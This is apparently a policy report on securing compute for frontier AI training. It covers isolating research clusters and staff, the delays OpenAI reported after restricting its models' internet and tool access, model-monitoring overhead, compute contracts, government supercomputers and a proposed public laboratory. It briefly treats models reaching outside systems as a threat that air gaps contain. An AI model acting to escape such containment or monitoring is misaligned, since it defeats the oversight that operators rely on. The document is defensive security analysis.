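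He assumes in his first point that people have to be where the machines are. The SL5 draft allows offices in other cities, such as San Francisco, connected to the data centre through encrypted links. Classified government computing works similarly, with cleared staff in secure rooms using machines at other sites. Researchers could therefore stay in the same city, but they could not work from home, and their office would have to meet the same security rules as the data centre.

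The rules for staff may be a bigger obstacle than the distance. Every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone, where anyone who is not a custodian of the weights needs an escort. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would have to vet nearly all of them as custodians, although most would never handle the weights, or pay custodians to accompany them all day. The requirement makes sense for a server hall but hardly for an office, and a later version of the draft may have to relax it.

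The remote offices also depend on long-distance encrypted links, which may not withstand a state attacker. Government agencies and their contractors can use encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the draft requires, but a private laboratory would need the government's cooperation to get them. The draft also requires traffic from a weight enclave to run through hardened, alarmed conduit whenever it leaves the Red Zone. Such conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but not between Iowa and California, so on a strict reading researchers in a distant office might be unable to query the model directly. If the links prove inadequate, Adler is right that the teams would have to move.

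His point about acting alone is harder to answer. A company that isolates its researchers slows its own work while its rivals carry on as before. OpenAI and Anthropic did restrict internet access within two weeks of each other, but they started with the least disruptive degree of isolation. A common rule would remove the disadvantage between the companies it covered, but it would not speed up the work or apply to competitors abroad. The objection is weaker for a research body with no products to sell, because delays hurt it less. It would still have to find researchers willing to work this way.

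Whether the benefits of training offline outweigh the drawbacks depends on the threat. Offline tasks and an offline cluster probably provide most of the protection against a model reaching outside systems, and having staff work inside the offline environment too adds little. Moving staff inside adds a lot of protection against a state trying to break in, because staff computers are among the easiest ways in.

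### How much research speed is lost

OpenAI has come closest to describing what developers lose by training offline. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, says that stricter security for the company's research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either.

The post describes how the delays arose. After the July incident, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and by mid-August a significant number of jobs involving Astra, a model then in development,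 were still waiting to move.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on its latest models intended for release, and the September pause lasted at most 11 days. These delays came largely from rebuilding a connected system in a hurry. A laboratory that designed its cluster to be offline from the start would avoid many of them, but importing software, escorting technicians and screening data would still cause routine delays.

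The August post gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. Isolation does not cause this overhead, because a connected cluster would need that monitoring too.

It is also unclear how well models learn from a stored web. Infocom, a Greek technology site, notes that stored pages and simulations may not work as well for training as free access to the open internet. A model can learn to read and search from saved pages, but for it to practice filling in forms or placing orders, someone has to build a simulation that responds realistically. OpenAI says that training does not need the live internet, which suggests that it expects little loss. But it plans to keep the restriction only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", so it apparently still sees some value in live access. A direct test would be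 to train the same model twice, with and without live access, and compare the results on live websites. Nobody seems to have published such a test, even for a small model.

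## What kinds of deal give a laboratory a dedicated cluster?

A laboratory can impose an air gap, escort technicians or cap outgoing data only if it sets the rules for its cluster, which depends largely on its contracts. It can build its own site, put its own machines in a rented building, have a partner build a site for it, reserve part of a large cloud, or have a cloud company install equipment on its premises. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic relied mainly on other companies' chips, under contracts worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A small research body cannot sign contracts that large, but it could get a dedicated cluster of several hundred to a few thousand chips and might be able to protect it to SL3.

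### Five ways to divide control

The arrangements differ in who owns the chips, who runs the building, who holds the keys and who can end the deal. "Keys" means both the encryption keys for stored data and the administrator passwords for the machines, which different parties may hold. The table shows the usual division, though a contract can change much of it.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Who runs the building | Who holds the keys | Who can end the deal |
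|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-built site | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory | No provider; a lender or public authority might intervene |
| Own machines in colocation | Laboratory, or a leasing company | Landlord | Laboratory | Landlord or laboratory, under the lease |
| Site built by a partner for one customer | Partner | Partner | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Reserved cluster in a large cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company for the management plane; the customer can hold the data keys | Usually neither side without a serious breach |
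| Provider's equipment on the customer's premises | Provider | Customer | Provider for the management plane; the customer can hold the data keys | Depends on the contract; the customer controls the door and the power |

### What the current contracts commit a laboratory to

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises the prospectus. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so the table has less detail on its deal with Oracle. The figure for that deal comes from *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (Observer, 2025).

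| Supplier and customer | Arrangement | Amount | Term | When the customer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, for Anthropic | Partner-built site, plus other cloud services | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a material breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Oracle, for OpenAI | Partner-built sites | $300 billion | Five years | Not public |
| Nscale, for Anthropic | Partner-built site | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or an unfixed material breach |
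| Google, for Anthropic | Reserved cloud capacity | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after an unfixed material breach |
| Microsoft, for Anthropic | Reserved cloud capacity | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After an unfixed material breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom, for Anthropic | Leased machines, close to colocation | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
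| SpaceXAI, for Anthropic | Another laboratory's self-built site | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

These figures change quickly. A confidential draft of the prospectus had put the Microsoft contract at $31.4 billion and the SpaceXAI agreements at up to $84.5 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story of 29 September. About 80% of the total in that draft was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Only a laboratory that expects to grow very fast can sign such terms. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals by stated amount would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter pace.

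### A site the laboratory builds itself

SpaceXAI built Colossus in Memphis to train its own models. By May 2026 the site had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. An owner can choose the walls, networks and staff before construction starts and has no landlord who could evict it, but it has to find the money, power and skilled workers. A new site with the 300 MW that Colossus had in March 2025 would cost about $7 billion at the $24 million per megawatt that Epoch AI's study implies.

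Colossus, which one laboratory built for itself, now has a competitor as a tenant. In May 2026 SpaceXAI was moving its training to the newer Colossus 2 and gave Anthropic full access to the original site, mainly for inference. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI was training its next model, Grok 5. Both laboratories therefore have reason to ask whether their parts of Colossus 2 have separate management planes.

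Willison (2026) quotes the original terms from a filing by SpaceX, the parent company. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. The parties have since enlarged the deal. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The notice rights now begin only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

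The ninety-day notice period is as long as the training run in the worked example. If the owner gave notice on the day such a run began, the laboratory would have no time to recover from a serious fault and would have to evaluate the finished model somewhere else.

### The laboratory's machines in another firm's building

Anthropic is adopting an arrangement similar to colocation on a very large scale. Under its Anthropic Direct strategy, partners provide the real estate and power and operate the data centre, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

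Broadcom, the main lessor, offers five-year leases on Google's TPUs, with some capacity online in 2026 and more from 2027. Neither party can cancel except on default, so Broadcom cannot take the chips back for a better-paying customer. A laboratory that runs out of money could still lose them in the middle of a training run.

Macquarie (2026) announced on 10 August that it, Anthropic and the Singaporean investor GIC would set up Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Each site will be purpose-built for Anthropic's needs, so the company could specify shielding, mantraps and separate staff areas before construction begins. However, Macquarie calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", meaning the main tenant but not necessarily the only one.

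Lenders will finance such projects before the laboratory has the revenue to pay for them. Anthropic announced a plan in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. The lenders were betting on Anthropic's future sales, which a research body with no products could not offer them.

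### A site built by a partner for one customer

Amazon's Project Rainier is the largest working example. Mint's *Explained* describes it as a campus dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, and it includes the 1,037 MW New Carlisle site. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services or pay Amazon the difference. That minimum covers all of Amazon's cloud services, so the price of Rainier alone is not public.

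OpenAI's Stargate sites, which include the 824 MW campus in Abilene, follow a similar pattern. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced the project in January 2025 as a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, reported that OpenAI wanted a more direct role in designing its infrastructure but still relied on Oracle for significant parts of it.

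Both partners are established companies, whereas Nscale, a London firm, was founded only in 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 460 MW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips from Nscale for six years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*. The chips should start running in late 2027 at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia. They will occupy the first of three buildings there, and the whole campus is planned for about 1.35 GW, according to TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*.

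The price works out at about $97 million per megawatt over the six years, or $16 million a year. The six-year total is four times Epoch AI's figure for building a site, but that comparison overstates the saving from building. Vera Rubin chips are newer than the GB200s in Epoch's study, and the rent also has to cover electricity, repairs, interest and Nscale's profit.

Anthropic and Nscale may expand their deal. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*, a Russian article on Nscale's amended prospectus, reports that on 29 September Anthropic exercised its right to contract for the second building. The companies then had 60 days, until 28 November, to negotiate in good faith. Signing would open a similar option on the third building. Holloway (2026), in *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal*, notes that the talks concern $45 billion on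 top of the existing agreement.

It is uncertain whether Nscale can deliver the first building. Sen's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract* reports that the company's November prospectus disclosed no binding commitments for the money it needs to perform the contract. The prospectus also showed a nine-month loss of $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million. About 50,000 of Nscale's planned 461,000 accelerators were running. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale considers delaying $35 billion IPO* relays a 10 November report that the company might postpone its stock-market listing until 2027.

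Anthropic pays only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and it may be able to leave without liability if delivery is late. These terms protect Anthropic's money, but a laboratory that had planned a secure training run for early 2028 might get out of the contract and still have no cluster. Young suppliers also have little security record to examine. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion agreement for a data centre in Norway with Volta Infra Holdings, a startup founded that January.

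### A reserved cluster inside a large cloud

In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs and well over a gigawatt of capacity by 2026, in a deal that Anthropic valued at "tens of billions of dollars". The contract's minimum has since grown to $114.5 billion through July 2033. Under this contract Anthropic buys a service from Google's cloud. The separate Broadcom leases also supply Google's chips, but they give Anthropic its own equipment for five years.

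A reservation guarantees the customer a quantity of computing, but not necessarily a separate building or management plane. The reported terms of the Google deal do not show whether it includes either. To get both, a laboratory would have to write them into the contract, along with control of its encryption keys.

Reserving a cluster is usually the fastest route, because the provider may already have the chips running, but getting computing quickly costs extra. Anthropic says that when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, the short-term computing it buys "typically carries a higher cost per unit".

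### A provider's equipment on the customer's premises

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a product called AI Factories. The customer provides a data centre and power, and AWS installs and operates the Trainium or Nvidia chips, the network and the storage, all for that customer alone. AWS advertises the product for training frontier models, among other uses, but its product description gives no price, contract length or named customer.

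The laboratory controls who enters the building and which cables leave it. AWS still runs the machines, although it says its Nitro hardware and firmware prevent anyone, including its own staff, from accessing sensitive workloads. This would be a strong safeguard if it works as described, but the laboratory has to trust AWS's design and its updates. An air-gapped site would also need a way to bring those updates in by hand, or an AWS team inside the building.

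### How responsibility shifts as a customer buys more service

Cloud companies call the division of security work between provider and customer "shared responsibility". Lambda, a US firm that rents out GPUs and has a contract of about $41.3 billion with Anthropic, explains this division unusually clearly for its single-tenant clusters. Its *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) compares three levels of service. In the fully managed version, customers run their programs through Kubernetes, software that assigns work to machines.

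| Control | Bare metal | Co-managed | Fully managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Customer | Lambda proposes changes and the customer approves them | Part of the managed cluster's network rules |
| Administrator access to the servers | Customer; Lambda only when the customer grants it for a limited time | Both; the customer can revoke Lambda's access | Lambda only |
| Updates to the operating system | Customer | Both, at agreed times | Lambda |
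| Monitoring and logs | Customer's own tools | Both, with a log of Lambda's actions | Built into the service |
| Upkeep | Lambda repairs hardware on request | Lambda also does routine maintenance | Lambda manages the cluster throughout its life |

At every level, Lambda supplies the dedicated hardware, guards and cameras, and encrypts stored data. The customer normally remains responsible for its users' accounts, for classifying its data and for any encryption inside its programs.

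The fully managed service requires the least work from the customer, but it takes away the administrator access that most of a secure laboratory's own rules would depend on. Such a laboratory should therefore choose bare metal, or the co-managed version if it lacks the staff. Revoking Lambda's access still leaves some risk, because technicians can touch the machines and someone who had access earlier could have altered the firmware.

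A secure laboratory would also need to change some features of the standard cluster. The cluster has an emergency management network with its own backup internet link, which would breach an air gap. Storage traffic inside the cluster is not encrypted by default, so a device hidden on the network that carries it could copy checkpoints as the machines saved them. Lambda's system creates a unique encryption key for the stored data when it builds the cluster, and a customer should find out whether anyone at Lambda keeps a copy of the key.

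Customers can pay for better physical protection, such as a locked cage or a room with solid walls from floor slab to ceiling slab. They can also control the badges and post their own guards. Lambda offers a SOC 2 audit for outside assurance, but FAI found gaps in how SOC 2 and other schemes cover AI data centres.

A laboratory has to ask about the landlord's staff as well as the provider's, because the provider may rent space in another company's data centre. Lambda reviews the SOC 2 reports of the data-centre firms where it operates, so at least some of its sites have another operator. Its contract with Anthropic depends on one such landlord, since either side can cancel $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure the facility lease in time.

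### Comparing the arrangements

The ratings below are judgements based on the contracts, Epoch AI's figures and RAND's definitions. They assume a careful laboratory and a cooperative provider. The last column gives the highest level that seems plausible, not one that any site has reached.

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost | Control | Highest plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-built site | Slow: often two years, longer if the grid connection is late | Very high at the start, then lower | Almost complete | SL5, once suitable chips exist |
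| Own machines in colocation | Months, if space, power and chips are available | High for the chips, moderate for the space | Strong over the machines, weaker over the building | SL3 in a shared building, SL4 in a whole one |
| Partner-built site | One to two years | Little at the start, but a long commitment | Strong if agreed before construction | SL4 |
| Reserved cloud cluster | Weeks to months | Little at the start, highest per hour for short terms | Limited to software and data | SL3 |
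| Provider's equipment on the premises | Months, once the building has power | High for the building, plus fees | Strong over the building, limited over the machines | SL3, perhaps SL4 |

The entries in the security column depend mainly on who runs the management plane and who vets the people with physical access. A partner-built site could in theory reach SL5 too, but the partner would have to apply the SL5 draft's rules to its own staff and subcontractors. A partner that builds for many customers has little reason to do that for just one of them. Every arrangement in the table also relies on chips from a few outside vendors, which makes RAND's advice on SL5 suppliers hard to follow.

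### What a small research body can get

At $2 per H100-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs about $17.5 million. They draw about 1.5 MW and would be enough to fine-tune open models or train small models from scratch. In about 117 days, they could also complete the smallest of the frontier post-training jobs estimated earlier. A small customer may pay more than $2, and Lambda's overview lists no prices or minimum size.

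The body could instead buy ten racks of GB200s, with 720 chips, for about $30 million and put them in a colocation site with 2 MW available. These chips match roughly 1,900 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and renting that many H100s would cost about $34 million a year. Buying therefore looks cheaper for a project lasting several years, even though the estimate leaves out space, electricity, repairs and staff. The body would also hold all the keys, and no provider could reassign its machines. But it would have to manage firmware, spare parts and faulty chips itself, so renting bare metal makes more sense for a team without experienced hardware engineers.

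With either option, SL3 is an ambitious but reasonable target, since RAND expects that a company could reach it within a year. A small cluster with no outside customers has fewer entry points to guard than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, though a small team also has fewer people to guard them. Before signing, the laboratory should secure a private cage or room, its own keys, a ban on emergency internet links, destruction of old drives, and a notice period much longer than its longest training run.

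Such a budget cannot pay for a complete frontier training run. Renting the 32,000 H100s for even the smallest final run in the earlier estimates would cost about $140 million. Adding experiments and failed runs, at the ratios seen at MiniMax and OpenAI, raises the total to between $600 million and $1.4 billion. The body would also struggle to rent such a large cluster for only 90 days, because suppliers finance new sites with contracts that last for years. At Nscale's rate, 48 MW for six years would cost about $4.7 billion. A body that needs frontier models but cannot afford this can study one on a smaller secure cluster, if a developer agrees to share its weights, or ask a government for computing time.

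## Can governments supply the cluster themselves?

As of November 2026, no government machine known to be in operation could complete the worked example in 90 days, and the fastest would need most of a year even with no other users. The US Department of Energy plans a system at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, that could do it in under two months. But the department has given no opening date, and in July Argonne was still looking for private investors for a machine of that size. Governments are better able to supply guarded sites and staff with security clearances, which companies find hard to get.

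### How long the example run would take

The example run takes about 1.25 × 10¹² H100-seconds, or 161,000 H100s running for 90 days. The table shows how long the run would take on each machine, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and exclusive use of the machine.

| Machine | Chips | Status in November 2026 | Owner or sponsors | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | Open since 2025 | UK government and University of Bristol | 7.3 years |
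| Lux, Oak Ridge | About 4,030 AMD MI355X | Open since 16 November 2026 | US Energy Department and AMD | 4 years |
| JUPITER, Jülich | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | Open since 2025 | EU and German public bodies | 1.7 years |
| El Capitan, Livermore | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | Open since 2025 | US nuclear security agency | 11 months |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Due in early 2026; opening unconfirmed | US Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle | 1.5 years |
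| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned, no date | US Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle | 54 days |
| Each EU AI gigafactory | About 100,000 | Planned | EU, member states and private investors | 54 days with Blackwell chips |

Lux, Equinox and Solstice would take about half as long if they used 8-bit numbers. The estimates for Blackwell machines assume that their chips are as fast as the GB200. The chip counts for the three machines that opened in 2025 come from their operators, but neither AMD nor the server maker HPE gives a count for Lux. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) calculated that count by dividing the machine's peak speed by that of one chip.

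In October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. But when Lux opened in November 2026, Oak Ridge called it the first major addition to the department's computing for its AI science programme, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Equinox is probably late, because Oak Ridge would be unlikely to describe Lux this way if a machine with more than twice as many chips were already serving the same programme.

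The Top500 list, the usual ranking of supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI training because it scores machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which physics simulations need, while AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Lux ranks only 14th, with about a sixth of the score of Frontier, an older machine at the same laboratory, because its designers concentrated on less precise arithmetic. LineShine, at China's national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, has led the list since June 2026, but its rank does not show how quickly it could train a frontier model.

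Most of these machines suit smaller jobs. With no other users, Lux could train a small 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP model from scratch for safety research in three to 29 days, and Isambard-AI could do it in five to 53 days. Lux could also complete the smallest of the post-training jobs estimated earlier in about 12 days. But many projects share a public machine, so a research team would get a fraction of it and wait proportionally longer.

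### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The European Commission's 2025 plan for AI gigafactories described up to five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips and funded by both public and private money. Any one of these sites could complete the example run if its chips were as fast as the GB200 and a single user had the whole site for two months.

The EU also has "AI factories", which are far smaller despite the similar name. One is HammerHAI in Stuttgart, which a group of German academic computing centres will run for researchers and companies, including start-ups. HPE says it costs €55 million and can run finished models at a peak speed of more than 15 exaflops, or 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Even if it could train at that speed, the example run would take about 2.6 years at 40% utilisation. It would probably take considerably longer, because peak speeds for running models are usually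 based on less precise numbers than training needs.

An EU body, the German federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg fund HammerHAI, and the UK government paid for Isambard-AI. Governments can therefore buy AI computing outright, but these machines have thousands of chips at most. For the largest machines, the EU and the United States have turned to private investors.

### Argonne's search for investors

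Solstice is part of the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes the programme's aim as using AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. A month before the launch, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* presented Solstice as the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories. Construction of Equinox was to begin immediately, but ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* noted that Solstice had no date.

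Nine months later, Argonne was asking companies and universities how they might help build and use a centre with 100,000 GPUs, with responses due on 21 August. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to supply chips and that Argonne expected much of the money to come from outside the federal government. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. Smith does not mention Solstice, but the site, chip supplier and size are the same, so the centre may be Solstice under a new name or a plan that has replaced it.

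The $6 billion price is plausible. At 2.7 kilowatts per chip, the figure in Epoch AI's study, 100,000 GB200s need about 270 MW. A site of that size would cost about $6.5 billion at the study's commercial prices, and newer chips would probably cost more. However, a request for information is not binding, and no investor appears to have announced a commitment since.

If it opens, the machine will match about 270,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly a sixth of the capacity Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Argonne says it would be the world's largest AI computing resource dedicated to science, engineering and medicine.

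The experiments, failed runs and final run for one model would occupy the whole machine for much longer than 54 days. They would take about a year and a half at OpenAI's ratio of final runs to research spending, or about eight months at MiniMax's. No other scientists could use the machine during that time, which would defeat the purpose of a national research centre.

Argonne's request leaves room for a smaller arrangement. Argonne asks organisations about using, co-funding or reserving capacity, and about a consortium that would give universities and medical centres more computing than each could buy alone. A safety laboratory could join such a consortium or reserve a few thousand chips. It would then need to ask the same questions that a cloud customer asks about the management plane and the other users.

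### What companies get in return

Lux has the clearest published terms. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Energy Department, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). AMD supplies nearly all the technology and part of the funding, and Oak Ridge operates the machine. The second machine, Discovery, is due in 2028.

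Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a server with eight accelerators). The Vanguard USA reports that about half will support the Genesis Mission and the rest will be available to AMD, while TechRadar describes AMD's half as for sale. The public half alone would take about ten years to complete the example run. A laboratory that used it would also share the machine with AMD's customers, so a public machine does not necessarily avoid the risks of a commercial cloud.

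The public half is already divided among projects. AMD lists efforts to design fusion power plants, build models for developing materials, and forecast river flow in the Tennessee Valley. These projects use AI for science, and some train specialised models, but none needs a frontier training run.

In November 2026 Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, said that it had started 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals and that they had secured $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). If all of that were computing at $2 per H100-hour, it would pay for more than three runs like the worked example. Split evenly, it comes to about $8.4 million per project, enough for 480 H100s for a year. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang.

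HPE will build two more machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin technology. According to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026), Mission will be fully deployed in 2027 and Vision in 2028. Without a chip count, outsiders can't calculate how long they would take to train a frontier model. Both are meant to run ordinary simulations as well as AI, so they probably won't be available for months of uninterrupted training.

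### Private data centres on federal land

The Energy Department is also offering land to companies that build their own data centres. In April 2025 it listed 16 federal sites as possible locations, and later selected four. These projects are large enough for frontier training, but under the published terms the government mainly leases out the land.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Who pays | Status |
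|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank | 10 GW | $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas power; SoftBank's energy company puts $4.2 billion into transmission | Lease unsigned in August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Over $100 billion of private money | Lease unsigned in August 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Not public | Lease negotiations began in July 2026 |
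| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | Department turned down proposals for now |

The first two sites are former uranium enrichment plants. SoftBank's plan would put 10 GW at Portsmouth alone, as much power as Epoch AI's hypothetical training run would spread over 23 sites. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says that the data centre "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but it does not promise public researchers any share of the chips.

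Paducah would have enough power for seven runs the size of the worked example at once, even on H100s. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes an investment entirely from private sources. Brookfield expects about 30% of the money to go to buildings and power and the rest to equipment, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The total comes to $56 million per megawatt, more than twice the figure implied by Epoch AI's study, perhaps because Brookfield is budgeting for newer chips. In July, Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the site.

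Plans for federal land can change quickly. The department advertised two plots at Oak Ridge in October 2025 and received proposals by December. By August 2026 it was declining them so that it could concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge later. At Savannah River, Amentum has been selected only to negotiate a lease, and the project still needs permits and security reviews, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*.

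Building a cluster on federal land does not make it secure. The department's announcements for Portsmouth and Paducah discuss jobs, electricity and winning the AI race, but mention no security standard for the machines. A laboratory that rented space there would have a private landlord, as at any other partner-built site. The department could make its land more useful by writing security requirements into the leases before construction, such as shielded halls or vetting of the operator's staff. Two leases were still unsigned in August, so it may have had time to do this.

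### Commercial clouds for classified work

Three plans from 2026 bring commercial AI technology inside the government's own security rules. They address several of the SL5 draft's hardest problems, including vetting and accredited buildings. No size has been published for any of them, and most of their stated uses are smaller in scale than frontier training.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, announced a cloud with Amazon on 30 June. It can process information up to Secret/Restricted Data, a classification that covers nuclear weapons design. NNSA (2026) says it is the first cloud authorised to handle such data across the whole agency. It connects laboratories and factories in different states so they can share design tools, run simulations and analyse data, and it will host the agency's first work for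 the Genesis Mission. The system is for using software and models securely, and there is no sign that it has the tens of thousands of accelerators a frontier training run would need.

CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos described a more ambitious service on 30 July. CoreWeave plans to run its AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres for US intelligence agencies and the military. Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. Constantin (2026) argues in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that clearance constrains this market more than chips do.

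The service would cover training as well as fine-tuning and running models, so it could in principle grow to frontier scale. But CoreWeave (2026) says the amount of computing will depend on the agencies' needs and on federal funding priorities, and the announcement mentions no site, opening date or customer contract. The service is also for government work, so an independent laboratory would need an agency's sponsorship to use it.

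A Pentagon plan reported in March would let AI companies train models on classified data. Some commercial models already answer questions about such data, but they do not learn from it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a defence official told MIT Technology Review that companies such as OpenAI or xAI might train military versions of their models on it. A copy of an existing model would be trained further on the classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon plans to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

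Further training of an existing model usually takes far less computing than pretraining, as the earlier estimates for post-training show, and adapting a model to one kind of intelligence report could take even less. The adapted model would be harder to protect than an ordinary one, because its weights could contain secrets from the data. For the same reason, the company could hardly take the new weights back to its commercial cluster.

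Vendors' accounts of demand also point to smaller jobs. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal AI Turns to Factories as Cloud Limits Emerge* (2026) reports on an April 2026 discussion where a Leidos executive said that agencies had a steady demand for inference, and that on-site systems often handle continuous work more efficiently than a cloud. The speakers all came from companies that sell such systems, so they had an interest in saying this. Still, the executive's account fits the designs of the classified clouds, which mostly give officials access to models that someone else has trained.

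### Proposals for a public frontier laboratory

Governments could go further and train frontier models in their own laboratory. The best-known precedents come from physics. A "CERN for AI" would follow the European particle-physics laboratory, which its member states jointly fund and govern, while a national project would follow the wartime Manhattan Project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

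*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a third form, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would bring frontier training runs together at facilities with extensive security controls. The partners would start with a pilot project and gradually invest more depending on its results. They would later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give countries and companies a strong reason to join.

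Belfield estimates that a frontier run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times as much as the worked example. He expects it to need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. His main reason for a joint project is that no university or start-up could raise that much, and few companies could.

The estimate of 5 gigawatts looks low. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would do a quarter as much work as Belfield's in about 100 days. To complete Belfield's run in the same time on 5 gigawatts, the chips would have to do about eight times as much work per watt as GB200s. Otherwise the project would need more power or a much longer run. The budget estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars is reasonable, since 10 gigawatts of data centre would cost about $240 billion by Epoch AI's figures.

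The proposal also depends on frontier runs continuing to grow. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less attractive if larger runs stopped bringing worthwhile gains, if algorithms improved a lot, or if training could spread across many sites. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is some evidence against continued growth. A public laboratory training models of that size would need about 32,000 H100s for each final run, and its budget could be in the billions, which a single large country could afford.

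### Would a public laboratory be safer?

Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one led by a technology company or a single state. An elected government can set a public laboratory's goals and require it to report to a legislature, while a private laboratory answers first to its owners. A public laboratory could also accept the delays of an air gap more easily because it has no products to sell.

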